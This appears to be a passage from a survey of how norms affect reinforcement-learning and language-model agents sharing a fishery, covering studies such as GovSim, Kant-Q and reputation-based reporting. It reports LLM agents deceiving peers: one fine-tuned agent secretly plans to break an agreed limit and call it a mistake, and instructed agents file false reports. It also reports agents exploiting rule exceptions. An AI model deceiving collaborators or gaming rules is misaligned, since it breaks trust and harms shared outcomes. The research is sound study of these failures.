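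The signal helps because it lets agents avoid fishing at the same time. If four agents each fish on half of the steps at random, all four will fish together on about 6 percent of steps. With a shared signal, two can fish when the number is odd and two when it is even, so no more than two ever fish at once. One group of four agents learned this pattern. Without the signal, agents in the same fishery all fished on every step, at about 40 percent of full effort. In another run, two agents with three signal values took turns fishing on two of the values and both rested on the third, which gave the stock time to recover.

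Across the settings tested, the signal raised the total harvest by 258 percent on average and widened the range of stock sizes that the agents could sustain by 46 percent. A few very large gains pull up the first figure. The results for eight agents show how much depends on the size of the fishery. At a stock multiplier of 1, the stock is just large enough to survive everyone fishing at full effort, and lower multipliers mean scarcer fish. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps:

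| Stock multiplier | Steps survived without signal | Steps survived with signal | Harvest without signal | Harvest with signal | Benchmark harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 314 |
| 0.4 | 11 | 491 | 5 | 160 | 418 |
| 0.5 | 482 | 500 | 142 | 194 | 523 |
| 0.7 | 499 | 500 | 121 | 212 | 732 |
| 1.0 | 500 | 500 | 482 | 525 | 1,045 |
| 1.2 | 500 | 500 | 1,046 | 1,051 | 1,254 |

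The benchmark in the last column is the maximum sustainable yield over 500 steps. Under this fishery's growth rule, this maximum is, per step, about 33 percent of the stock the water would hold if nobody fished.

At a multiplier of 0.4, the stock collapsed without the signal and survived with it, but the agents still caught only 38 percent of the benchmark. At 0.7, both groups preserved the stock, and the signal raised the harvest from 17 to 29 percent of the benchmark. Turn-taking was therefore much better at preserving the fishery than at making it productive. The catches were about equally fair with and without the signal.

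The signal did not always help. With two agents at a multiplier of 0.5, it reduced the harvest by 9 percent. With 64 agents at 0.8, it only delayed depletion of the resource from 22 steps to 67. Danassis and colleagues also report that another learning algorithm, DDPG, never found a sustainable strategy in any setting, with or without the signal. The number of signal values mattered less. For 32 agents, anything from 16 to 48 values produced large gains, so a designer doesn't need to know the exact size of the group.

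This turn-taking is a convention, and it's a norm only if agents treat fishing out of turn as a violation, which these agents have no way to do. A newcomer that fished on every step would face no sanction, and the others could respond only by changing their own fishing effort.

### How groups settle on useless or harmful rules

When agents learn a norm by copying one another, nothing checks whether the norm is good. In Vinitsky and colleagues' planting game, some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early on and punish those who don't, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved, and the bonus for punishing reinforces the pattern. Any agent that switches to red then gets punished, even though a switch by the whole group would leave half the agents better off and none worse off.

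The classifier can also learn a norm that has nothing to do with the task. When Tang and colleagues tried a version of it in a two-player coin-collecting game, both agents came to punish every action. If agents punish everything, their classifiers predict disapproval of everything, so every punishment earns the bonus. The agents got their reward from the bonus and never learned to collect coins. A larger group might be less prone to this, since two agents have only each other to copy.

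A useless rule can take hold even without punishment. Oldenburg and Tan started three agents with no norms and let them learn by watching one another. The agents converged on a shared set of norms, but many of these served no purpose. If one agent avoids something by chance, the others may take this for a norm and avoid it too, which then looks like further evidence of the norm. The agents' built-in aversion to violating norms keeps the rule in place even if breaking it would benefit everyone. Oldenburg and Tan expect agents to develop better norms if they consider which ones are worth following.

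A rule that is useless in itself can still help agents learn a useful one. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) built a foraging game with 24 kinds of berry, one of them poisonous. The poison took effect only after 100 steps, cutting the reward for each later berry from 4 to 1, and agents without a norm never learned to avoid it. In other groups, the game visibly marked any agent that ate the poisonous berry and gave others a net reward of 15 points for hitting the marked agent with a beam. These agents learned first to punish and then to avoid the poison. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, helped them avoid the poison even better, apparently because it gave them more practice at punishing.

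The extra taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, mainly in the third and fourth tenths of it. Each justified punishment took a net 20 points from the group, and once agents had learned to punish accurately, the pointless rule mostly lowered the total. The game's rules included the taboos and the reward for enforcing them, so the experiment shows how agents learn to enforce a rule but not how they come up with one.

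A harmful norm could punish restraint. Suppose agents fire at anyone standing near unpicked apples, because such agents are usually competitors. An agent that guards a patch so that it can regrow spends more time near apples than one that strips it and moves on, so it gets hit more often. If the classifiers learn from these early fights, the group will discourage guarding, which it needs for the apples to regrow. A designer can look for this problem by training several groups from different random starts and comparing their stocks and harvests. But a designer who then chooses which group's norm to keep is again setting the standard.

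## Norms for language-model agents that share a resource

Most of the agents described so far began training with no knowledge of fishing. Language models learn from human text, which includes a good deal about overfishing, so they may already lean towards restraint. A designer can also state a norm in plain words in the instructions a model receives before it acts. This doesn't change the model's weights, and the norm disappears if the designer deletes the sentence. Reinforcement learning does change the weights, so findings about instructed models may not apply to models trained that way.

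### A lake that doubles every month

Much of this work uses or adapts GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. Five agents, each running a language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month they privately choose their catches, then learn who took what and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. The simulation ends after twelve months, or earlier if the fishery collapses, which happens when fewer than 5 tons remain.

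If the agents take H tons from a full lake, 100 − H tons remain, and these double to 2(100 − H). The lake is full again the next month only if 2(100 − H) is at least 100, so H can be at most 50 tons, or 10 tons per agent. If the stock is smaller, the group can take up to half of it without causing a decline. Over twelve months, 10 tons a month is 120 tons per agent, which GovSim counts as 100 percent efficiency. The true maximum is 130 tons, because the agents can empty the lake in the last month without losing any later catch.

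The GovSim lake recovers from overfishing more easily than the lake in the running example, where the stock grows by at most 30 percent a round even when it is tiny. A half-empty GovSim lake refills after one month without fishing, and a planner would choose to deplete it only with a monthly discount factor below 0.5. The danger is in the first harvest, which happens before the agents can talk. If each agent takes 20 tons, no fish are left.

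### Telling agents the limit

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the original experiment and added new models, with three runs of each. Without any norm in the instructions, only three of twelve models sustained the fish stock for the full year. GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 caught almost exactly the sustainable amount, while GPT-4o caught too little and reached only 59 percent efficiency. With the other nine models, the stock collapsed within about two months. Groups running GPT-4o-mini shared the fish equally, at 20 tons each, and emptied the lake in the first month.

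Curvo and colleagues then added a sentence based on the question "What if everybody does this?" It told each agent that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. The program filled in the sustainable catch for the current stock:

| Model | Months survived without the sentence | Months survived with it | Efficiency with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 12.0 | 100% |
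| GPT-3.5 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 74% |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 6.7 | 43% |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 17% |

The sentence also raised GPT-4o's efficiency to 97 percent, so it helped a group that had harvested too little as well as groups that had harvested too much. But it gives the correct harvest limit as well as the moral question. *Theory of Scene* (2026) omits it from a no-discussion version of GovSim, arguing that it supplies reasoning the agents should produce themselves. Curvo and colleagues didn't test the question without the limit, so their results may show only that many models stay within a correct limit when given one. Llama-3-8B never exceeded the limit but still left almost half the possible harvest uncaught.

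The wording of the task also affected the models' behavior. In another version, the agents shared a house and had to remove trash before it made the house unlivable. Curvo and colleagues describe this as mathematically equivalent to the fishery, yet GPT-4o-mini and Llama-2-13B, which had emptied the lake in a month, lasted all twelve months. Renaming fish as trash would not affect a Q-learning agent, which receives only states and rewards.

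Discussion can spread a norm from one model to another. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished in the first month, then cut its catch after the others proposed a limit of 10 tons, and the group survived the year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, average survival fell to 6.3 months. With three, the fish stock collapsed in the first month, before discussion could save it.

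Other variants change who makes the rules. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), agents elect leaders who propose harvest policies, and candidates who want to maximise the group's reward win most often. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the right to seize everything left in the pool. The agents still learn about these policies and rights by reading a description of their situation, not through training that changes their weights.

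### Putting the same question into Q-learning

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) builds the question "what if everyone did this?" into the learning update instead of a prompt. Each agent uses a table of Q-values for the GovSim lake, not a language model, to choose among eight monthly catches from 0 to 50 tons. After each harvest, the agent finds out whether all the others chose the same amount. If they did, it makes the usual Q-learning update. Otherwise, it leaves its table unchanged.

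Each Q-value therefore estimates what an agent would get if everyone took that amount. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, so taking 10 tons each from a full lake forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 to each agent. If everyone asks for 20 tons or more, each gets 20 on average and nothing afterwards. If everyone takes 15, the remaining 25 tons double to 50, and the agents then do best by resting for a month and returning to 10 each, for a total value of 15 + 0.9² × 100 = 96. Taking 10 is best, and the agents should learn this without anyone calculating the limit for them.

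Results for five agents, averaged over five training runs, were:

| Learner | Months survived | Catch per agent | Equality | Over-usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning on own catch | 1.0 | 20 | 0.90 | 99% |
| Q-learning on the group's average catch | 12.0 | 113 | 0.70 | 16% |
| Kant-Q, exploring independently | 5.4 | 50 | 0.95 | 62% |
| Kant-Q, exploring together | 12.0 | 120 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Best common policy, calculated | 12.0 | 120 | 1.00 | 0% |

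In the first row, unconstrained learners request about 48 tons each and empty the fishery immediately. GPT-4-turbo's restraint without a norm must therefore come from something these learners lack, presumably its training on human text. The result in the second row depends heavily on exploration. With more random actions during training, the same method learned to catch almost nothing.

Kant-Q succeeded only when the agents explored together, using a shared random seed so that they all tried the same catch at the same time. When they explored independently, their catches almost never matched, so they rarely learned anything. But agents that always act alike never find out what they could gain by taking more than the others, so training does not teach them to resist that temptation. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that a Kant-Q agent does not detect or punish an agent that ignores the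 rule. Kant-Q also requires identical agents with the same choices.

### Norms that agents propose and vote on

Agents can also write their own limit instead of receiving one. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAMAS 2026) describes a fishery designed for this. Each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, and its catch is proportional to that effort and to the stock. It must consume a fixed amount every round and starves if its savings run out. It may also pay to punish another agent. At the end of the round, every agent proposes a norm and the group votes. The text that all agents read in the next round includes the winning sentence.

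Gupta and colleagues first tested the design with ten simple agents that followed programmed rules. These agents tended to copy the strategies of wealthier ones, and the median of their proposed catch limits became the norm. When the program switched off punishment after 15 rounds, the stock ran out sooner. The researchers then varied the size of the punishment and the growth rate, with 100 runs of each combination. Heavier punishment generally lengthened survival at growth rates from 0.25 to 0.75, though not steadily. This range makes sense because a very slow-growing stock can run out even under moderate fishing, while a fast-growing one needs less protection.

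Each condition with language-model agents had ten trials of up to 50 rounds. Some agents started with an altruistic belief, such as preserving the lake for future generations, and others with a selfish one. At a growth rate of 0.2, altruistic groups survived longer if they ran one of the larger models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek-R1. Groups running smaller models collapsed early regardless of their starting beliefs. At a growth rate of 0.6, DeepSeek-R1 groups lasted nearly 50 rounds, and groups running the other two larger models lasted about 30. At this higher rate, the choice of model accounted for about 28 percent of the variation in survival, and the mix of starting beliefs for only 2 percent.

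Some altruistic groups running smaller models starved in the richer fishery because they harvested too little. Suppose an agent has 10 units saved, needs 5 a round and follows a norm that allows it only 4. It loses a unit every round and starves in the eleventh, even if the lake is full. Gupta and colleagues end the survival count when the first agent starves, so a short survival time can mean either overharvesting or excessive restraint. A trained agent with a heavy penalty for exceeding a low limit could fail in the same way if its reward didn't also penalize starving.

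Voting seems to have helped more than watching successful neighbours. In tests on three models, groups with only the vote survived 27.1 rounds on average, compared with 17.6 for groups that could only learn from one another's results and 16.2 for groups with neither. But GPT-4o gained little from the vote. With the vote alone, its groups survived 16.7 rounds, while those of the other two models averaged 32.3.

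### When agents can report one another

A vote does little to stop an agent that ignores the result. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report violators, whom the program could then permanently remove from the fishery. The lake started with 3,000 fish and had a growth rate of 0.3. Between 4 and 20 agents shared it for 15 rounds, with instructions that required sustainable fishing and honest reporting. Half of the agents were bad actors. Some had been fine-tuned (trained further) on bad advice or insecure code unrelated to fishing. Others were not fine-tuned but were instructed to win at all costs.

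Under the simplest mechanism, any report removed the agent it named. The fine-tuned bad actors broke the norms more often than comparable good agents, but most of their reports in the fishery were accurate. They had a selfish reason to report overfishing, since it reduced their own catches. Agents instructed to win filed so many false reports that most of the group was gone within three rounds.

To discourage false reports, Ye and Steinhardt gave each agent a reputation:

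ρ = (2 + v) / [3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)]

Here v is the number of an agent's reports that a checker confirmed, f is the number it rejected, and k sets the penalty for false reports. An agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. If k is 3, one false report reduces it to 0.33, a second to 0.17 and a third to 0.10. The checker, a small language model, investigates an accused agent only when the reputations of the agents reporting it add up to at least 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger an investigation, but four are needed if they come from agents that have each made two false reports.

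The scores below compare how well each mechanism removed violators while sparing compliant agents. A score of 1 is no better than chance:

| Mechanism in the fishery | Fine-tuned bad actors | Bad actors with instructions to win |
|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 3.14 | 0.81 |
| Check every report first | 3.76 | 1.24 |
| Also remove anyone whose report fails the check | 4.23 | 1.62 |
| Use reputations with equal weights | 7.65 | 1.25 |
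| Use reputations with growing penalties | 4.47 | 1.91 |

Growing penalties did not always work best, but they worked reasonably well against both kinds of bad actor. The comparison has no fishery without enforcement and measures removals of agents rather than fish, so it can't show whether enforcement saved the stock or raised the harvest. Even if the stock did recover, this could be partly because fewer agents were left to fish, as with Perolat and colleagues' time-out beam.

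False reports would probably also be a problem in reinforcement learning. Agents with that beam learned to fire at any rival, whether or not it had overharvested. If agents lose nothing by reporting, training could reward false accusations in the same way.

### Training on descriptions of other people

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, changed what a model had learned about people and then put it in GovSim. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on synthetic documents about how people use AI. One set described users who mostly wanted to help others, and another described users who mostly wanted to exploit them. The tasks and settings were the same. In the fishery, every agent had instructions to maximise its own long-term income:

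| Group of five | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| All original model | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
| All prosocial | 6 of 15 | 9.3 |
| All antisocial | 0 of 15 | 1.1 |
| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 |
| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 |

A single antisocial agent ruined the lake in every run. It took 23.3 tons on average in the first month, when each of the others took 10. After promising to limit its catch, it exceeded its stated limit in 82 percent of the months that followed.

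One run shows why the others couldn't recover. The antisocial agent, Luke, took 30 tons in the first month, so the lake held only 60 the next month. Luke agreed to a limit of 10 tons and privately planned to take 12 and call it a mistake. But with 60 tons in the lake, the sustainable catch was 6 tons each. If all five had obeyed the limit, they would have left 10 tons, and the lake would have been empty a month later. The others must have caught less than the limit, because 30 tons remained in the fourth month, when Luke took half. The agreed limit had the same flaw as a fixed quota, and Luke's cheating made it worse.

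Prosocial training did not improve on the original model, and groups of five prosocial agents did noticeably worse, perhaps because an agent can believe that people are helpful without knowing how much to fish. The fine-tuned models also sometimes failed to answer in the required format. Kumar and colleagues gave every model 100 steps of reinforcement learning to reduce these errors, but this training rewarded correct use of the software, not restraint. One antisocial agent had a similar effect with a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, but half of the runs with the original version of that model already ended in collapse.

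### Rewarding a norm during training

Some studies train language models towards a norm, but in games without a stock that can run out, so they do not test whether a model would give up fish now to protect a future harvest. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a reward that encoded moral values. The norm therefore shaped the model's updates directly, as it does when a designer subtracts λv from a fishing agent's catch. The researchers found that this training could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games.

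*MoralReason* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to train models towards a chosen moral framework, and tests them on moral scenarios not used in training. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates what a selfish or a morally motivated player should do in a Prisoner's Dilemma and fine-tunes GPT-4o to copy those choices, without using reinforcement learning.

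A model may also have to infer an unstated norm. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a newcomer in a grid world, such as a café, where the other agents share an arbitrary hidden rule. The rule might forbid part of the room or prescribe the shape of a queue. The newcomer earns its task reward minus λ for each sanction, and the program publicly marks every violation with a red cross. After 200 steps, the newcomer carries the norm it has inferred into new test episodes, where it succeeds only if it finishes its task without a violation.

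The best language model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55 percent of episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44 percent, but reached 91 percent when Li and colleagues told it the norm, so it had more trouble finding the norm than following it. The models revised their beliefs mainly after their own violations. They learned less from seeing others sanctioned and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol kept believing that a move was forbidden although it had seen other agents make it 173 times without being sanctioned.

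Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 norms and tested it on 17 others of the same types. The best version, trained both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions, raised success only from 0 to 13.7 percent, which is consistent with 7 successes in 51 episodes. Its beliefs still hardly changed after it watched other agents. A larger model might learn more, but agents like this would be poor at learning a catch limit from their neighbours. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier model avoids part of this difficulty by training a separate network directly on the group's punishments.

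### What carries over to reinforcement learning

The studies differ in where the norm is and in what changed the weights:

| Study | Where the norm is | What changed the weights | Stock that can run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvo and colleagues | Instructions | Nothing | Yes |
| Gupta and colleagues | Instructions that agents rewrite by vote | Nothing | Yes |
| Ye and Steinhardt | Instructions, with removal for violations | Fine-tuning of some agents on unrelated data | Yes |
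| Kumar and colleagues | Limits that agents agree in discussion | Fine-tuning on descriptions of AI users | Yes |
| *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* | Weights | Fine-tuning on calculated choices | No |
| Tennant and colleagues | Weights | Reinforcement learning with moral rewards | No |
| *MoralReason* | Weights | Reinforcement learning towards a moral framework | No |
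| Li and colleagues | A belief that the agent forms in each episode | Reinforcement learning, in one experiment | No |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Q-values | Q-learning, without a language model | Yes |

No published study appears to have used reinforcement learning to train a language model to harvest a shared resource under a norm. A trained group would also need a limit that falls with the stock, because the arithmetic of the lake applies to any agent. The survival times of instructed models are much weaker evidence about how trained agents would behave. An agent without language can't follow a sentence about what would happen if everyone overfished, and a language model might stop following it if training rewarded only the model's own catch.

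## Testing whether the norm caused the improvement and whether it lasts

A group that stops overharvesting after a designer adds a norm may have stopped for another reason, such as a better learning rate or a lucky starting stock of fish. It may also resume overharvesting when the norm's penalty disappears, the fish breed more slowly or a new agent arrives. A simulation makes these possibilities fairly easy to check, because the designer can rerun the same fishery and change one thing at a time.

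### The comparison

A fair test takes five steps:

1. Fix the growth rule, the starting stocks, the episode length and the discount factor, and compute the socially optimal harvest for exactly those settings.
2. Train norm-bound agents, unconstrained learners and, where the program can share rewards between agents, learners with a common reward. Give all of them the same algorithm and the same number of episodes.
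3. Tune every group equally. If the designer tries 20 penalty weights, the unconstrained learners should get 20 tries at settings such as the learning rate. Then train every group again with several new random seeds.
4. Freeze the policies, run test episodes, and report the harvest before and after fines along with survival, equality and the stock left at the end.
5. Remove the penalty, let the agents continue learning, and measure again.

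If the common-reward learners fall as far short of the optimum as the norm-bound agents do, the shortfall probably comes from the learning method rather than the norm.

Several seeds are necessary because runs vary so much. Suppose harvests have a standard deviation of 100,000 units between runs. The difference between two group averages then has a standard error of about 82,000 with three runs per group, and still about 45,000 with ten. Matching runs across groups can reduce this noise. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2022), McKee, Leibo and colleagues used the same training maps for the first run in each condition, another set for the second runs, and so on. In a fishery, matched runs could share the same sequence of starting stocks.

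A control group fined at random would show whether the content of the norm matters. Tang and colleagues used an untrained defection detector as a similar control.

### An invented example

This invented example uses the growth rule of the running example. The lake starts with 20,000 units, and an episode lasts nine rounds. Unconstrained learners take 1,500 units a turn and empty the lake in the fourth round. The norm sets a limit of 500 units with a penalty weight of 4. Each norm-bound agent takes 510 units every turn and incurs a penalty of 40 each time. The optimal plan is to wait two rounds, take 2,338 units in the third, and fish out the lake over the last six.

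| Measure | Unconstrained | With the norm | Optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds completed | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Total harvest | 25,400 | 22,950 | 45,700 |
| Efficiency | 56% | 50% | 100% |
| Harvest after fines | 25,400 | 21,150 | 45,700 |
| Over-usage (limit of 750) | 100% | 0% | 86% |
| Equality | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average turn of a harvest | 9 | 23 | 28 |
| Stock left at the end | 0 | 26,000 | 0 |

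Survival time tripled with the norm, but the factor of three comes from the length of the episode, so it is a poor measure of the norm's success. In a 200-round episode, the same behaviour would raise survival from 3 rounds to 200.

Judged by total harvest, the norm looks like a mild failure. The harvest fell by 10 percent, or 17 percent after fines, and reached only half the optimum. Measured against the maximum sustainable yield, it would have reached 68 percent instead of 50, so the optimum has to cover the same horizon as the harvest.

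The norm gets a perfect score on over-usage, even though every agent broke the norm's own limit on every turn. The optimal plan scores lower because it fishes out the lake at the end. The measures of equality and harvest timing also favour the norm.

The stock left at the end explains the disagreement. The norm-bound agents left 26,000 units, more than they started with and slightly above the most productive level, so the limit was too strict for a nine-round episode. Over 200 rounds, however, the same agents would take 510,000 units, 67 percent of the optimum and 20 times what the unconstrained learners take.

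### Removing the penalty

Switching off an internal penalty has no effect on frozen policies, because the agents no longer learn from their rewards. To find out whether restraint lasts, the designer has to let the agents keep learning without the penalty, ideally for as long as they trained with it. Agents that observe the current limit should continue to see it, so that only the penalty changes. The designer also needs to clear the stored experience of DQN agents, because its rewards include the old penalties.

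*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) describes a test of this kind in three two-player games. A planning agent learned to give the players extra rewards and punishments that promoted cooperation. After 4,000 episodes, the researchers turned the planning agent off and ran another 4,000. According to *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), mutual cooperation was then 99.6 percent in one game, 53.8 percent in another and 0.48 percent in the third.

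Cooperation lasted in the Stag Hunt, where the best response to a cooperating partner is to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, so one or both players learned to defect again.

By the same reasoning, two patient agents with fast-growing fish might continue to hold back, but ten agents with slow-growing fish would probably go back to overharvesting. Such a relapse is evidence that the penalty caused the improvement, and the designer will have to keep it in place.

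A useful summary is the share of the improvement that remains after the penalty is removed. If a group harvests 20,000 units without a norm, 500,000 with the penalty and 140,000 once it is removed, the group has kept (140,000 − 20,000)/(500,000 − 20,000), or a quarter, of the gain. A high share is convincing only if the agents still explored enough to discover what overfishing would earn them.

### Signs that a norm is failing

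A norm can pass the main comparison and still fail when conditions change:

| Failure | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is too strict | The stock stays above its most productive level while the harvest is far below the optimum | Raise the limit in steps and retrain |
| Growth has changed since the designer set the limit | The stock keeps falling although violations don't rise | Change the growth rate during a long test |
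| Agents obey only the letter of the rule | There are few violations, but the stock falls and agents use exceptions often | Close the exception and retrain |
| An unconstrained newcomer exploits the others | One agent's catch is far above the rest | Replace one compliant agent with an unconstrained learner |
| The outcome depends on the start | Some runs last to the end and others collapse early | Vary the starting stock and the number of compliant agents |

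### Changes in growth and rewards

A harvest limit that is too strict can become too generous if the resource starts to grow more slowly. The agents in the invented example take 2,550 units a round from a lake that can replace up to 3,750. If disease cuts the growth rate from 0.3 to 0.2, the lake can replace at most 2,500. A stock of 26,000 units would at first fall by only about 50 a round and take more than 100 rounds to run out, so a nine-round test would miss the problem.

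*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) suggests a way to measure the response to a sudden change. The experimenter compares a disturbed run with an undisturbed one and records when the disruption begins, when performance is worst and when recovery ends. Suppose a disease reduces the lake's fish stock from 28,750 units to 20,000. The undisturbed runs would look the same under the share norm and the fixed quota of 750. After the disease, catches would recover under the share norm but not under the quota, as in the earlier comparison that started from 20,000 units.

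A change in rewards can also make a penalty ineffective. Suppose each fish is worth 1 point, and an agent is penalized 1.5 points for every fish it catches above the limit. The agent then has a net loss of 0.5 points on each extra fish. If the value of a fish doubles and the penalty doesn't change, the agent has a net gain of 0.5 points. A fine that the regulator collects in fish avoids this, because the fine rises in value along with the fish.

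In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested how changing rewards affect methods in which agents reward or penalise one another. One method, MATE, uses tokens of fixed value. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a token must be worth at least 1 to sustain cooperation, so if all payoffs tripled, it would have to be worth at least 3. In a harvest game with 12 agents, MATE did slightly better than the other methods while rewards stayed constant. When rewards changed during training, it held up under only one of the four patterns of change.

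Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, bases the incentive on the differences between agents' rewards, so it grows and shrinks with them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DRIVE swaps the payoffs of a lone defector and its victim, which makes cooperation the better choice whatever the scale of the rewards. Over 20 runs per method, DRIVE maintained cooperation under all four patterns, with brief dips when rewards came close to zero.

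DRIVE depends on agents reporting their rewards honestly, since a false report could penalise an agent that did nothing wrong. The main harvest comparison measures when agents collected apples, not how many they collected. The experiment changed only the rewards, not how fast the apples regrew, so it doesn't show that DRIVE could correct an outdated harvest limit.

### Keeping to the letter of the rule

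Gupta and colleagues' starving agents show why a designer might want an exception to a catch limit. Suppose the limit is 750 units, but agents that took fewer than 100 in the previous round may ignore it. An agent can then alternate between 99 and 1,500 units, averaging almost 800. Five such agents take an average of nearly 4,000 units a round, more than the lake can ever replace, without breaking the rule.

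Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this behaviour norm avoidance. In one of the thesis's examples, households draw on a shared pool of energy and may buy more from the national grid only if they have used less than the optimal amount. A household therefore uses slightly too little from the pool so that it can buy and store power before prices rise, and the unused shared energy can go to waste.

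Alcaraz built six small test cases, each with one agent and a few states. The policy with the highest reward behaved as intended in only one of them. To correct this, Alcaraz had agents avoid violations first, then avoid taking advantage of exceptions they had brought about themselves, and maximise reward only after that. This version behaved as intended in four cases. A more elaborate version, which lets the agent use an exception that arose while it was legitimately pursuing another goal, behaved as intended in all six.

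This test is modest because Alcaraz designed the cases and decided what counted as correct. None of them involves harvesting or several learning agents. Alcaraz also warns that agents could trigger exceptions for one another, which the thesis's method doesn't prevent. In a fishery, two agents could do this if the rules let an agent exceed its limit whenever a neighbour had caught little.

### A newcomer among compliant agents

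A share norm can fail if even one agent ignores it. Suppose four agents in the running example each take 2.6 percent of the stock per round, while a newcomer takes 1,500 units. Starting from 20,000 units, the stock runs out in round 39. By then the newcomer has caught about 57,600 units and each of the others about 13,500. The newcomer would have caught about 147,900 units if it had complied for 200 rounds, so overfishing looks like a mistake on its part.

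A learning agent might still choose to overfish. With a discount factor of 0.99 per turn, the newcomer's catches from overfishing are worth about 26,000 units at the start, compared with at most 15,300 for complying. A more careful newcomer could take 1,200 units a turn indefinitely, catching 240,000 over 200 turns while the others would get about 113,000 each. The lake would survive, so survival time alone would not reveal the exploitation.

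Testing a newcomer therefore means comparing its harvest with what it would have earned by complying. *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison with five DQN agents gathering apples. Four agents followed a rule to collect at most three apples at a time, while the fifth could take up to five.

The compliant agents could not fine the defector, but they could boycott it. A detector identified the violator, and each compliant agent learned from its own reward minus B times the defector's reward, where B is the boycotting ratio. This gave them a reason to take apples that the defector would otherwise have collected. The last column below adds up the average returns of all five agents:

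| Condition | Average compliant agent | Defector | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone complies | 984.7 | – | 4,924 |
| One defector, no boycott | 976.0 | 1,063.3 | 4,967 |
| B = 0.5 | 963.8 | 1,013.9 | 4,869 |
| B = 1.0 | 949.5 | 891.7 | 4,690 |
| B = 2.0 | 909.9 | 818.0 | 4,458 |

Without a boycott, the defector earned 8 percent more than it would have by complying. A boycott ratio of 1 or more removed that advantage but also reduced the compliant agents' returns. The boycott hurt the group more than the violation did, since the group total was slightly higher with an unpunished defector than when everyone complied. The experiment shows how to deter a defector, but it does not show how to protect a resource from one, because in this game a new tree appears elsewhere whenever one dies.

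Sun and colleagues also tested two agents that could comply or defect among eight that always complied. Before the boycott, each of the two earned more by defecting, whatever the other did. With a boycotting ratio of 2, an agent earned 728.1 if both complied and 481.0 if it defected alone. If both defected, each earned 677.8, and an agent that switched to compliance would have earned 683.1. That difference is small enough to be noise, so two defectors might not learn to comply.

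How well a newcomer does can depend as much on the rest of the group as on the newcomer. McKee and colleagues placed one agent among five from another population in HarvestPatch, a six-player apple game. None of the agents had a norm. The visiting agent earned the most when it had trained on a single map and the other five had trained on 10,000, and the least when this was reversed. Because its reward depended so heavily on the other agents, an experimenter should report every agent's harvest, not just the newcomer's.

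McKee and colleagues also tested agents on 100 maps they had not trained on. The gap between familiar and new maps almost disappeared once agents had trained on about 1,000 maps. Training with a larger population made behaviour more varied but had no significant effect on rewards in HarvestPatch. A norm that works on one map may therefore depend on that map, and adding more kinds of training partners may not correct this.

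### Dependence on the starting point

The same norm can save one fishery and fail in another that starts with fewer fish or fewer cooperators. *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* analyses this in a population where strategies spread if they earn more. The resource recovers when

(1 + θ)x > 1

where x is the share of cooperators and θ is the rate at which they restore the resource, relative to the rate at which defectors deplete it. If θ is 0.2, more than 83 percent of the population must cooperate before the resource grows.

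In this model, a large enough fine during abundance makes full cooperation stable, but depletion also remains stable, however large the fine is. In one example, a population that started with 35 percent cooperators and a resource level of 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) ended in collapse, while one that started with 90 percent cooperators and a level of 0.7 reached full cooperation. Only a fairly small range of starting points led to full cooperation.

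Fines that apply only during scarcity cannot keep everyone cooperating when the resource is abundant, because the fine fades as the resource recovers and defecting again brings a higher payoff than cooperating. With one set of payoffs, half the population ends up cooperating, but the resource is gone. This is a reason to enforce a catch limit before the stock runs low. However, the model contains no reinforcement learning, and its thresholds may not apply to trained agents.

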